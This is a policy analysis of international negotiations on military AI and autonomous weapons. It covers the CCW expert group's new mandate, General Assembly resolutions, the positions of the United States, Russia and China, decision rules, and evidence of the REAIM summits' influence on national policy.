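The parties kept Schialer's deadline and the number of meeting days the United States had proposed. Supporters of a treaty gave way in stages on the kind of instrument the talks would produce. During the last night, according to Løvold, a "framework protocol" became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with both binding and non-binding elements. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate".

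Under the final decision, the group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that explains how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. It will also consider whether the law needs further development. The parties formally endorsed the elements from September, so the group has an agreed text to start from. It will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for ten days in 2028.

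The change of verb mattered less than the headlines suggested, because the 2021 mandate also used "elaborate". Under that mandate, however, the group had to elaborate only "possible measures". It now has to write the instrument itself, which is a real step forward, although the new mandate does not require it to include any bans.

Press reports of an accord by 2028 also need some care, because 2028 is the deadline for the group's report to the parties. A binding protocol is still possible, but only after several more steps:

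1. The group agrees on a text by consensus.
2. It recommends, also by consensus, that the parties adopt the text as a protocol.
3. The parties adopt the protocol, again by consensus.
4. Twenty states agree to be bound, and the protocol enters into force six months later.

Even if everything went smoothly, a protocol adopted in late 2028 could not take effect before 2029. Russia, the United States or any other party could stop it at any of the first three steps.

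Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC considered that majority a strong signal, but under the CCW's rules a majority could not decide the matter.

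### What UNODA, UNIDIR and SIPRI do for the Geneva talks

UNODA provides practical support through the CCW's Implementation Support Unit, a small team in Geneva that helps the chair, circulates documents and tells delegations how to attend. According to UNODA, the unit sent a note with the arrangements before each of the two GGE sessions in 2026. The Review Conference gave the unit one more full-time post to handle the extra work. Ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700.

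UNODA also connects the GGE in Geneva with the General Assembly. It collected states' views for the Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, and in 2025 the UN held informal consultations on the same subject. The Dutch government's briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, explained the GGE's mandate to the participants. Such briefings are useful because about a third of UN members are not parties to the CCW.

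The Secretariat favours a treaty. In a video message to the Review Conference, Guterres asked states to move towards one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and he had wanted a legally binding agreement in 2026. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Her office must support the group for the next two years, including the delegations that refused Guterres's request.

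UNIDIR and SIPRI supply research and explanations but have no vote. UNIDIR has published comparisons of governments' proposals, which help delegations see where their positions overlap. In 2020, SIPRI and the ICRC published a joint study that divided human control into limits on the weapon, limits on where it operates, and ways for people to supervise it. The GGE's elements contain measures of all three kinds, though the group may not have taken them from the study, since governments were making similar proposals at the time. Laura Bruun of SIPRI later examined the two-part approach and what states might put under each part.

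### The General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Austria leads these resolutions, which are separate from the Dutch and South Korean ones on military AI. The 2025 text passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations. In it, the Assembly asked the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In the preamble of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly refers to the 2024 resolution on military AI and asks for the two discussions to complement each other.

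On 29 October 2026, the First Committee approved a stronger text that called on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Support had barely changed despite the stronger wording.

States could vote for this resolution in support of negotiations and still prefer a non-binding result, which helps explain why 163 countries voted for it while Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 in favour of a binding instrument or open to one. The Assembly also includes dozens of states that have no vote in the CCW. Still, the resolution makes it harder for opponents to argue that there is little demand for negotiations, although the Review Conference declined to start them three weeks later.

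### AI in nuclear command

In resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the General Assembly demanded that states keep human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against.

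Support was much weaker than for the military AI resolution, which received 167 votes on the same day. Six of the nine states that voted against have nuclear weapons, and the other three nuclear-armed states (China, India and Pakistan) abstained. Yet France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all endorsed the REAIM summit's call in 2024 for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

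Differences between the two texts may explain this. The summit document was voluntary and concerned actions critical to a decision on nuclear use. The Assembly made a demand, tied it to "the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and extended it to the systems that carry warnings and orders. That wider scope addresses the danger of false warnings, which SIPRI has studied. The Assembly was also asking nuclear-armed states to accept outside expectations about some of their most secret equipment. Without their votes, the resolution mainly records what other countries want from them.

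### The Security Council's debates

The Security Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, three days after the Review Conference, in a high-level open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric argued there that no weapon or technology should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control", according to the ICRC's *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026).

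Such debates bring the subject to ministers and ambassadors who deal with current wars, and they give the ICRC a prominent place to speak. They are unlikely to lead to binding rules, because any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and two of them, Russia and the United States, are the main opponents of a treaty mandate in Geneva.

### Why the UN's civilian AI bodies leave out military uses

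The General Assembly agreed the terms of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members review existing research and publish one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. Governments and others discuss the report and share experience at the dialogue, which lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

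The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI. Both came out of the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and the dialogue is meant to support development and narrow the gap between countries with and without digital technology. The First Committee already discussed military questions. Leaving them out probably also made the panel easier to accept, since few defence ministries would welcome a UN body of scientists examining their systems.

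This division is awkward for general-purpose models. A language model that summarises patient records for a hospital can also summarise intelligence reports for a military headquarters. The panel could review research on how often such models produce fabricated information, and an army could learn from its report. But the panel's mandate does not cover what happens when an officer uses the same model to rank targets, and it cannot ask armed forces for their records of failures.

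Civilian evidence would not be enough, because enemies try to mislead military systems. A company might also change a model for a military customer, for example by removing a safeguard that blocks certain requests, so findings about the public version might not apply to the military one.

In the General Assembly's military AI talks, by contrast, delegates can discuss targeting but have no standing scientific panel to advise them. UNIDIR, SIPRI and invited experts provide some advice, but none of them has a mandate from states to produce a yearly assessment. Governments could easily improve this by putting the civilian panel's published findings on the agenda of the military talks and asking specialists which of them apply in combat, which would not require the panel to take on military work. Governments may also reconsider both civilian bodies when they review the compact at the Assembly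 session that opens in September 2027, but extending those bodies' mandates to military AI would be far harder.

### Are there too many forums?

Just Security calls the current arrangement fragmented and warns of confusion, scattered effort and lost momentum. It recommends a universal UN process, preferably an open-ended working group, as a "center of gravity" for military AI.

A single process would especially help small delegations, because one diplomat could follow one agenda instead of preparing for several meetings with different documents. It would also include the states that have not joined the CCW, as well as Russia, which REAIM does not invite. Governments would find it harder to avoid a question by saying it belongs in another forum.

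The GGE in Geneva and the General Assembly's talks could each leave the hardest cases to the other, such as those on the border between autonomous weapons and decision support. Suppose software proposes 50 targets and an officer approves each after a few seconds. The government using it can say that a human chose every target and its timing, so the system falls outside the GGE's description of an autonomous weapon. In the General Assembly's talks, another government could object that the officer had no real control and that the case belongs in Geneva.

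Supporters of parallel talks point out that the subjects require different people and different results. A protocol on weapons requires military lawyers and exact definitions. Advice on buying software requires engineers and companies, who can attend a REAIM summit more easily than a treaty negotiation. Nuclear command directly concerns nine countries. A single group would have to divide its time among these subjects or split into subgroups much like the present forums.

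Separate forums also limit the damage when one stalls. In November 2026, the CCW parties could not adopt an agenda. If all UN work on military AI had been part of that conference, the same dispute could have delayed all of it. But the First Committee had already approved its resolutions by majority vote, and preparations for Nairobi could continue.

The timetable for 2027 gives some idea of the burden:

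| Date | Meeting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1-5 March | GGE, Geneva | Autonomous weapons |
| 7-8 April | REAIM summit, Nairobi | Military AI |
| During the UN's science and technology forum | Global Dialogue, New York | Civilian AI |
| 30 August-3 September | GGE, Geneva | Autonomous weapons |
| October and early November | First Committee, New York | All disarmament subjects |
| 10-12 November | CCW parties, Geneva | Conventional weapons |

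Not counting the First Committee, these meetings take at most 17 days, and the structured dialogue on military AI will add more. A large foreign ministry can manage that more easily than a mission with two or three diplomats, so countries with small missions would benefit most from fewer or better coordinated meetings.

The CCW has been the main forum on autonomous weapons since 2014, and its parties spent 30 days on a single text between 2024 and 2026. They failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because Russia and the United States objected and the consensus rule let them block it. The number of forums therefore does not explain the lack of binding rules. A merged process that worked by consensus would give the same governments a veto over more subjects, and majority voting might drive them away.

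The decision rule therefore matters more than the number of meetings. For now, there is a stronger case for keeping the talks separate and linking them more clearly. The GGE and the structured dialogue could, for instance, discuss the same borderline example and compare their answers. UNODA supports both and could suggest this, but governments would have to agree.

### Why the order of the 2026 votes mattered

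The First Committee voted on autonomous weapons on 29 October and on military AI the next day, before governments knew what the CCW parties would decide in November.

Creating a rival process on autonomous weapons in October might have given opponents in Geneva a reason to stop cooperating. It would also have been premature, since Schialer's draft mandate was less than a week old and closed-door consultations on it had begun only the day before the vote. Supporters instead used the resolution to put pressure on the CCW parties. The pressure was not enough, but the committee had finished its work for the year by the time supporters knew that.

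Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to seek them outside the CCW, but that their decision depends on what the GGE achieves in 2027 and 2028. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could contain clear bans, as the one on cluster munitions does, but it would probably begin without the main military powers. The GGE's two-year mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait.

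The First Committee's next regular opportunity is in October 2027. By then the GGE will have held two sessions, so governments will know whether it has begun to write an instrument or is still debating what one should contain. The timing problem could return in 2028 because, if the CCW parties meet in November as usual, the First Committee will again vote before they decide whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

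## Why do the United States, Russia and China disagree about the forum?

The United States rejects any UN role in governing AI. Russia would accept UN talks on military AI if every state had a veto, and China supports a new UN process. The choice of forum matters to all three because it affects who takes part, who writes the first draft and who can block it.

| | 2025 resolution on military AI | June 2026 exchanges | Preferred forum |
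|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Stayed away | Outside the UN |
| Russia | Against | Attended and submitted a working paper | UN Disarmament Commission (UNDC) |
| China | For | Attended | A new UN process |

### The American objection to the UN

In 2024 the United States was one of the 22 governments that submitted the first resolution on military AI, according to the UN Digital Library's record of the draft. A year later it voted against the second. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and American troops. It argued that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI, saying its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles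 for AI.

The American argument is stronger as a warning about later steps than as an objection to the 2025 resolution, which only arranged three days of talks. The General Assembly cannot give armies binding orders, but the process has grown every year. The Assembly asked for a report in 2024 and a meeting in 2025, and the 2026 text provides for a longer dialogue. Governments can also cite non-binding texts later as evidence of what the law requires. A state that expects to dislike the eventual rules therefore has a reason to object early, although a treaty would bind the United States only if it joined.

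The American objection extends to civilian AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 for the new scientific panel on civilian AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to The Republic, an American newspaper. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach". Russia, China and many American allies voted for it.

The American vote on military AI is also part of a broader change in how the United States votes on disarmament. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) describes how the American delegation demanded votes that year on texts that the First Committee had usually adopted without one, including a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. It was the only delegation to vote against the resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty. The Arms Control Association connects the vote on military AI to President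 Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance" in the technology. The two explanations are compatible, and both suggest that rewording the resolution would not have won the American vote.

The American position on the UNDC is harder to explain as self-protection. The commission adopts recommendations by consensus, so the United States could have let it discuss emerging technologies and then blocked any text it disliked. Instead, the United States opposed the agenda item itself in 2026, for reasons that Just Security describes as similar to the American sovereignty argument. Agreeing to the item would have meant accepting the UN as a proper place to discuss the subject. American diplomats would also have had to block proposals one by one, in front of the many states that wanted recommendations.

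The United States still takes part in some talks that the UN administers. It attends the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where it proposed a non-binding document in November 2026, and it joined the consensus on the UN's new cyber mechanism. But it insisted that the mechanism must not add "exorbitant costs" and that the UN should only facilitate voluntary help for countries that need training. The United States seems to tolerate UN talks when they have a narrow subject and give it a veto.

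The main weakness of the American position is the lack of an alternative. The US delegation told the First Committee that it welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". But work under the US-led Political Declaration had stopped by then, and three months later the United States declined to endorse the REAIM document in A Coruña. Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected the UN. It could still use the Nairobi summit to show what kind of engagement it wants.

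The American vote on the third resolution, in October 2026, is unconfirmed because the South Korean government's report gives the number of states in favour but does not name the opponents. The United States did vote against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, and nothing it has done since suggests a change of policy on military AI.

### Russia's case for a veto

Russia has opposed the resolutions for different reasons. In November 2025, its delegate told the First Committee that the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use, according to UN Transcripts. The delegate argued that criteria such as "trustworthy" are unknown in humanitarian law and lack general support. The delegate also said the sponsors had ignored Russia's proposal to study how existing law applies.

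The complaint has some merit. The sponsors took much of the resolution's vocabulary from the REAIM summits, so they were asking Russia to accept language that other governments had developed at meetings it could not attend. That explains why Russia criticises REAIM so harshly. But the organisers excluded Russia because it had invaded Ukraine, and the Dutch delegate said the sponsors had held open consultations on the UN draft.

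Russia opposes binding rules on military AI and thinks the resolutions put too much emphasis on danger. Its delegate called it "unacceptable to exaggerate the risks" and said that AI in weapons can make errors and miscalculation less likely. This may be true of some systems, but the delegate offered no evidence. Even if it is true, it is not an argument against rules on testing, which would help to show which systems reduce errors.

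At the June 2026 exchanges, Russia said it could accept an inclusive dialogue that worked by consensus and engaged all the major powers. It had already complained that the 2025 resolution did not explain how states would approve the final report. UNODA was to write the report by itself, whereas under a consensus rule Russia could have insisted on changes.

Russia uses "inclusive" to mean open to all states. It objected to paragraphs that encouraged the participation of campaign groups, academics and companies. Excluding these groups would be a serious loss in talks on military AI, because companies know how their systems work and governments often do not.

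Russia prefers to discuss military AI in the UNDC, arguing that the commission includes every UN member, specialises in disarmament, has experience in writing recommendations and could agree on practical guiding principles. In 2025 Russia added that the commission could hold the discussion at no extra cost, although the Geneva exchanges were also cheap.

Russia's June 2026 proposal to use the UNDC was probably more than an attempt to embarrass the United States. Russia had already suggested the commission in November 2025, and Belarus named it as a suitable forum at the same meeting. Just Security calls the June proposal "perhaps mischievous" because Russia knew that the United States had just kept emerging technologies off the commission's agenda. The commission would still be a poor choice for states that want results soon, because the United States would first have to agree to discuss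 the subject, and every member would then have to agree to adopt a text.

Russia does not demand consensus on every AI question. In late November 2026, it put its own resolution on civilian AI to a vote in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, despite American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The resolution excludes military uses and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. A year earlier, Russia had called it "counterproductive" to apply human rights law to military AI.

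Russia was thus willing to let a majority overrule 57 states on civilian AI while demanding a veto on military AI. This weakens its claim that it wants consensus for the sake of inclusiveness. The difference is not necessarily hypocritical, because many governments treat national security as a special case.

### China's support for a UN process

China voted for the 2025 resolution and backed a new UN process at the June 2026 exchanges. Just Security reports that China also accused the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies. According to Reaching Critical Will's record, China explained its vote on autonomous weapons in the First Committee in 2025 but not its vote on military AI. Its reasons for supporting the military AI resolution are therefore less clear than the American and Russian reasons for opposing it.

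China recommended working through the UN even in 2023, when it endorsed the first REAIM document. It did not endorse the next two. China has good reason to prefer the General Assembly, where every country has an equal vote and developing countries are in the majority. It can present itself there as a supporter of international cooperation while the United States votes no. At REAIM, a small group of countries, most of them American allies, chooses the hosts and organises the drafting.

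The best argument for China's position is that a universal forum gives countries without advanced military AI a say in rules that could affect them. The talks are also more useful with China present, because it is one of the states such rules would most need to restrain. But a government gives up little by supporting talks until they produce rules it has to follow.

China's policy on autonomous weapons illustrates this. It supports a treaty that would ban some of them, but its description of those weapons is very narrow. In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, China listed five basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

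- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

If the ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, it would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. A drone swarm that finds and attacks vehicles by itself would not be banned if its operator could recall it. Commanders already have reason to avoid a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks regardless of the target, because it might attack their own troops.

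China would ban only some autonomous weapons and allow others as long as people could suspend them at any time and they complied with humanitarian law. The GGE's draft covers far more weapons because it includes any that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. China can therefore support a ban in principle without giving up much, and its support does not mean that it agrees with what other states want to prohibit. Just Security expects China to be cautious about anything that would limit its current military advantages.

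### The sponsors and the states that want a treaty

The Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and Kenya want talks to continue whether or not the major powers cooperate. None of them has an arsenal large enough to shape military AI, so they gain more from common rules than the largest powers do. As hosts and sponsors, they can also influence the agenda, which they could not do in talks between the United States, Russia and China.

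The Netherlands and South Korea have tried to build support gradually. The Dutch delegate said in 2025 that they had consulted governments individually, in small groups and in open meetings, and had worked with a core group from several regions. By the vote that year, 63 states had joined as co-sponsors. About 80 states and observers took part in the Security Council debate that South Korea chaired that September.

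Spain and Kenya have been more prominent in REAIM, though Kenya also helped submit the 2024 UN draft. Kenya is particularly interested in access to technology and training. Just Security suggests that the Nairobi summit could be most useful by giving countries in the global South better access to the people who develop military AI, many of whom do not attend UN meetings.

This approach asks little of governments in order to keep them involved, which frustrates some states that want stricter rules. Mexico voted for the 2025 resolution but questioned its premise. It warned against a "narrative of the benefits" of military AI, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*, and argued that talk of efficiency encourages more efficient militarisation instead of preventing wars. Mexico also objects to the term "responsible use" and wants clearer language on human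 control. Russia objects to the same term, but because it wants fewer restrictions.

Most campaigning for a treaty concerns autonomous weapons. Austria and 30 co-sponsors submitted the 2025 resolution on them, according to Stop Killer Robots. Treaty supporters point to the growing use of such weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. Deen describes this growing use as a reason for the renewed calls for rules. Supporters fear that armies will be harder to persuade once they have bought these weapons and built their tactics around them.

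Treaty supporters tend to prefer a forum that can decide by vote, even though Russia and the United States could stay out of the resulting treaty. The treaty could still affect them indirectly if countries that joined refused to buy, host or help use the banned weapons.

### What a consensus rule would gain and lose

If states want to adopt recommendations in the new structured dialogue, or in a working group that might follow it, the terms of that body will have to include a decision rule. In 2028, for example, a group of states might propose that armies should give operators enough time to check each target that software suggests, and should tell other states about serious failures. Even as a voluntary recommendation, this would be more specific than anything the Assembly has adopted on military AI.

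If the dialogue worked by consensus, Russia could object that the proposal exaggerates the risks. The United States, if it attended, could object to a UN body advising its troops on how to choose targets. Supporters would then have to weaken the text until no one objected. The final version might encourage states to "consider sharing experience" of training operators, which nearly every government could accept without changing its practices.

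With majority voting, the original proposal could probably pass. Russia and the United States might ignore it, but it could still help the governments that voted for it. A defence ministry buying a targeting system could require the supplier to prove that operators have enough time to carry out checks. If several countries did this, an American company might change its product for all its customers, including the US government.

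The votes on the 2025 resolution show roughly how much text a consensus rule could remove. The committee voted separately on 14 paragraphs, and 11 of them received at least one vote against, according to Reaching Critical Will. Those 11 included the paragraph affirming that international law applies and the one that set up the Geneva exchanges. Under a consensus rule, a single determined opponent could have removed any of them. Some would probably have survived, because a government may vote against a paragraph but be unwilling to block the whole resolution over it.

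The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons provide evidence for both sides. In September 2026, the GGE adopted a set of elements by consensus, which the Netherlands welcomed as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). But the text contains no specific bans, and two months later the consensus rule blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The gain in participation is less certain. It would differ between the three major powers:

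- **China** already supports a UN process and attended the exchanges without being promised a veto.
- **Russia** also came in June 2026, when there was nothing to veto. Just Security expects it to join a new process if only to prevent results it dislikes. A consensus rule might make Russia more willing to accept a result, but it is probably not needed to get Russia into the room.
- **The United States** blocked discussion of emerging technologies in the UNDC, which already works by consensus. A veto was therefore not enough to win its cooperation there. Just Security considers it almost certain that the current administration would not engage directly with UN talks on military AI.

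In the near term, then, a consensus rule would probably remove a lot of content from the texts and bring in few additional participants. That could change under another American administration. One that wanted to rejoin the talks might find it easier if a consensus rule already allowed it to block unacceptable results. But the other states would have to accept weaker texts for years in the hope that this happened.

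The best decision rule also depends on the subject. Consensus makes sense for measures that need particular states to cooperate. A crisis line between two rival armies is useless unless both answer it, and a promise to announce drone exercises achieves little if only one side makes it. The case for majority decisions is stronger for advice on testing, buying or supervising AI, which can help a country even if its rivals reject it.

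States could also seek consensus first and vote only if that fails, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. The United States had agreed to negotiate the treaty only if the talks worked by consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013, and supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority a few days later. The United States voted in favour, while Russia and China abstained. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and China joined in 2020.

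| Decision rule | Likely participation | Likely content |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Russia and China; United States doubtful | General principles and voluntary steps |
| Majority | China and probably Russia; United States unlikely | More specific recommendations, which opponents may ignore |
| Consensus first, then a vote | Similar to majority voting | Specific recommendations, after more effort to win over opponents |

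The arms trade talks were easier to rescue because the three states that blocked the treaty were not the world's largest arms exporters. On military AI, Russia and the United States would be the most likely objectors, and they would see a later vote as a way around their veto. Seeking consensus first would still force supporters to hear their objections and address any that were reasonable. It would also give Russia and the United States a reason to compromise, because blocking consensus would no longer stop the text.

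## Do these bodies influence what states write and what armed forces do?

UN bodies and research institutes have influenced what states write about military AI, most clearly in the A Coruña summit document. Some governments also report that the REAIM summits and consultations helped them write national policies, but they have published few details. There is no good public evidence that this work has changed how any army chooses its targets.

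Influence on what states write and influence on what armed forces do need separate evidence. A government can put an expert's phrase into a declaration without changing what its army does, and an army can adopt a safeguard for its own reasons years before diplomats write it down.

### How to recognise influence on a text

Two documents can contain the same idea without one author having borrowed it from the other. The evidence for a link comes in three grades:

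- **Explicit citation.** The drafters of the later document name the earlier one, so they certainly knew of it.
- **Shared wording.** The same phrase or list appears in both documents without credit. The drafters may have borrowed it, or both groups may have taken it from somewhere else.
- **Similarity.** The same idea appears in different words. This is weak evidence, because officials and researchers attend the same meetings and face the same problems.

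Even an explicit citation does not prove that experts changed anyone's mind, since states may already have held the idea.

### "Responsible by design"

The best-documented case of an idea passing from an expert report into a text that states endorsed is GC REAIM's "responsibility by design". In paragraph 4 of the REAIM Pathways to Action, the endorsers "take note" of the commission's report and single out its emphasis on this idea. In paragraph 9, they invite governments, companies and others to develop and promote a "responsible by design" approach. The commission had published its report, *Responsible by Design*, less than five months earlier.

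Paragraph 4 is an explicit citation, but diplomats often use "take note" to express neither approval nor disapproval. Paragraph 9 has only shared wording, but it is better evidence that the endorsers accepted the idea, because they recommend it themselves in that paragraph.

They also narrowed it by leaving out the institutions that use AI, such as armed forces. GC REAIM wanted ethical and legal compliance built into these institutions as well as into each system, but paragraph 9 covers only the stages of a system's life, from planning to decommissioning. An army could follow paragraph 9 by asking more of its engineers, without changing how its headquarters approve attacks.

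States already had much of GC REAIM's idea. Their 2024 resolution applied international law to the whole life cycle of military AI, starting before the design stage. According to the Secretary-General's report, some states had told the UN by April 2025 that AI should be designed to improve compliance with humanitarian law. In July, two months before the commission published its report, Persi Paoli and colleagues at UNIDIR recommended "compliance by design". GC REAIM mainly added a memorable name and a fuller explanation.

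Governments also influenced the commission. Dutch, South Korean and Spanish ministries commented on its drafts during 2025, so the three REAIM hosts could help shape the report before they cited it. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, a serving Australian Army officer, was one of its expert advisers. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described this as a chance for the army "to have a seat at the table".

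### Doctrine and rules of engagement

UNIDIR's influence on the summit document is harder to trace, because the document does not mention the institute. The most promising link concerns the last of the ten recommendations in UNIDIR's road map. Persi Paoli and colleagues advised armed forces to govern AI with instruments they already have:

- doctrine, the written guidance on how an army fights
- "tactics, techniques and procedures", the instructions for particular tasks
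- after-action reports
- rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force

Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) had also discussed these existing military tools in a note for GC REAIM that May.

Pathways to Action recommends procedures that ensure accountability, "including through doctrine, Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs), rules of engagement" (paragraph 19), and adds after-action reviews in paragraph 20. Paragraph 19 lists its instruments in the same order as the road map and for the same purpose.

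This wording is shared, but any military lawyer would know the terms. Participants in the 2025 regional consultations had also stressed the need for up-to-date rules of engagement, and some states were writing military AI doctrines, according to Afina. The drafters could therefore have taken the idea from governments.

UNODA's summary of the views that states sent in early 2025 does not mention doctrine or rules of engagement, which suggests that few governments were emphasising them at the time. UNIDIR advised all three REAIM hosts and probably had some influence on paragraph 19, though nobody outside the drafting can confirm this.

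### Other links between the documents

Several other ideas moved between governments, UN bodies and the summit:

| Idea | Earlier source | Later text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train people before they use a system | Dutch reply to the Secretary-General, 2025 | Pathways, paragraph 13 | Shared wording |
| Regional centres of excellence | 2025 regional consultations | Pathways, paragraph 24 | Shared wording |
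| A UN process on military AI | UNIDIR's reply to the Secretary-General, April 2025 | Secretary-General's recommendation, June 2025 | Similarity |
| Subjects for the 2026 exchanges | Secretary-General's report | Resolution 80/58 | Explicit citation |
| Leaving out nuclear weapons | Latin American and Caribbean objections, 2025 | Pathways as a whole | Similarity |

One of the closest matches in wording comes from a government, the Netherlands, which told the Secretary-General that armed forces should train and familiarise personnel with AI before deploying it, so that they understand its "capabilities and limitations". In paragraph 13, the endorsers ask for a "structured training and familiarisation phase before operational use" for the same reason. As a founder of REAIM, the Dutch government could bring its idea to the summit without going through a research institute.

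The endorsers also showed that they valued governments' views most. They noted the Secretary-General's report, "particularly States' contributions included therein", meaning the governments' own replies rather than his conclusions or the experts' submissions.

UNIDIR called for a UN-led platform two months before the Secretary-General recommended a dedicated process, but several states had already suggested one. According to UNODA, the General Assembly cited his report in resolution 80/58, but only as a subject for discussion.

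The consultations may also help explain why the summit document stopped mentioning nuclear weapons after 2024. Afina reports that some Latin American and Caribbean states said the earlier passage could legitimise weapons their region has long opposed. Nuclear-armed states had different reasons to want the subject left out, while some participants from other regions wanted REAIM to do more on it. The hosts may have dropped the passage to win over Latin America, but doing so did not persuade Brazil.

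States have most readily accepted expert ideas that require little of them. They adopted GC REAIM's phrase about design, but not its call for a binding agreement on nuclear decisions.

### What governments have changed at home

Afina's study of the 2025 consultations is the main evidence that REAIM has affected national policy. Participants reported that the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed their national strategies, and that several countries were writing AI guidelines for their armed forces. African governments had developed many of their strategies in 2024 and 2025, and participants took this timing as a sign that the 2024 consultations had raised awareness.

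Some also said that REAIM discussions had informed their legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to conduct these reviews, but a summit could still improve them, for example by prompting lawyers to ask how a system performs after a software update.

These reports are encouraging but hard to check. Afina does not name the countries that credited REAIM or say how many there were. There appears to be no public count of national policies, legal-review procedures or training courses that cite REAIM or UN work on military AI.

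The closest thing to a count is a list of eight countries whose AI strategies came up at the consultations: Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Viet Nam. Some of the strategies are general ones that might apply to the armed forces, but governments may have written them because of civilian AI, regardless of the summits. Ghana and Kenya later endorsed Pathways to Action, while Egypt and India did not.

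National policies may also influence whether states endorse REAIM documents. States told UNIDIR that having a national policy made it easier to endorse one, while states without a policy cited that as a reason for not endorsing. Good policies among endorsers would therefore not prove that REAIM produced those policies.

Some of the best-known national policies are older than the summits. The UK Ministry of Defence set up an AI ethics panel in 2021, according to its report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), and published its policy on responsible AI in 2022. NATO adopted its principles of responsible use in 2021. The ministry's 2025 report came from its "Responsible AI Senior Officers", a title similar to the "Chief Responsible AI Officer" that the A Coruña endorsers later suggested. The summit may have spread a practice that some governments already had.

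Countries that are new to the subject could benefit most, because their officials can copy arrangements that other states already have. At the consultations, one state described a unit within its armed forces that checks whether military AI complies with humanitarian law, and another had a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. The public account does not connect either one to REAIM.

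### What buyers would ask for

UNIDIR's tabletop exercise offers some evidence about how principles might affect a purchase. Participants divided their votes among ten safeguards for each kind of system. For decision-support systems, they gave these shares to two of the safeguards:

| Region | Repeated legal reviews | Independent outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| Asia-Pacific | 17.9% | 1.1% |
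| Europe and North America | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| West Asia and the Middle East | 17.6% | 4.4% |

An even split would have given each safeguard 10 per cent. Legal reviews had a larger overall share than that in every region, but their share varied by system, falling to 3 per cent for electronic warfare in West Asia and the Middle East.

Independent review had little support in three of the five regions. Researchers and companies also took part in the exercise, and the votes do not represent official positions. But if defence ministries have similar preferences, they will accept their own checks more readily than outside inspections. Their conduct would then remain hard to verify even if it improved.

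Military procurement is a good place to look for real change. SIPRI (2026) describes it as the bridge between an army's strategic needs and what it can do in operations. A ministry that refused to buy targeting software without test records would have put a principle into practice. A new contract clause would also be much easier to document than a change in how commanders think.

### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

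Wars are the hardest test of whether governance affects conduct. *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), reports that military use of AI has been documented in several recent conflicts. Armies' use of AI in war is well established, but its role in a particular attack is usually much less clear.

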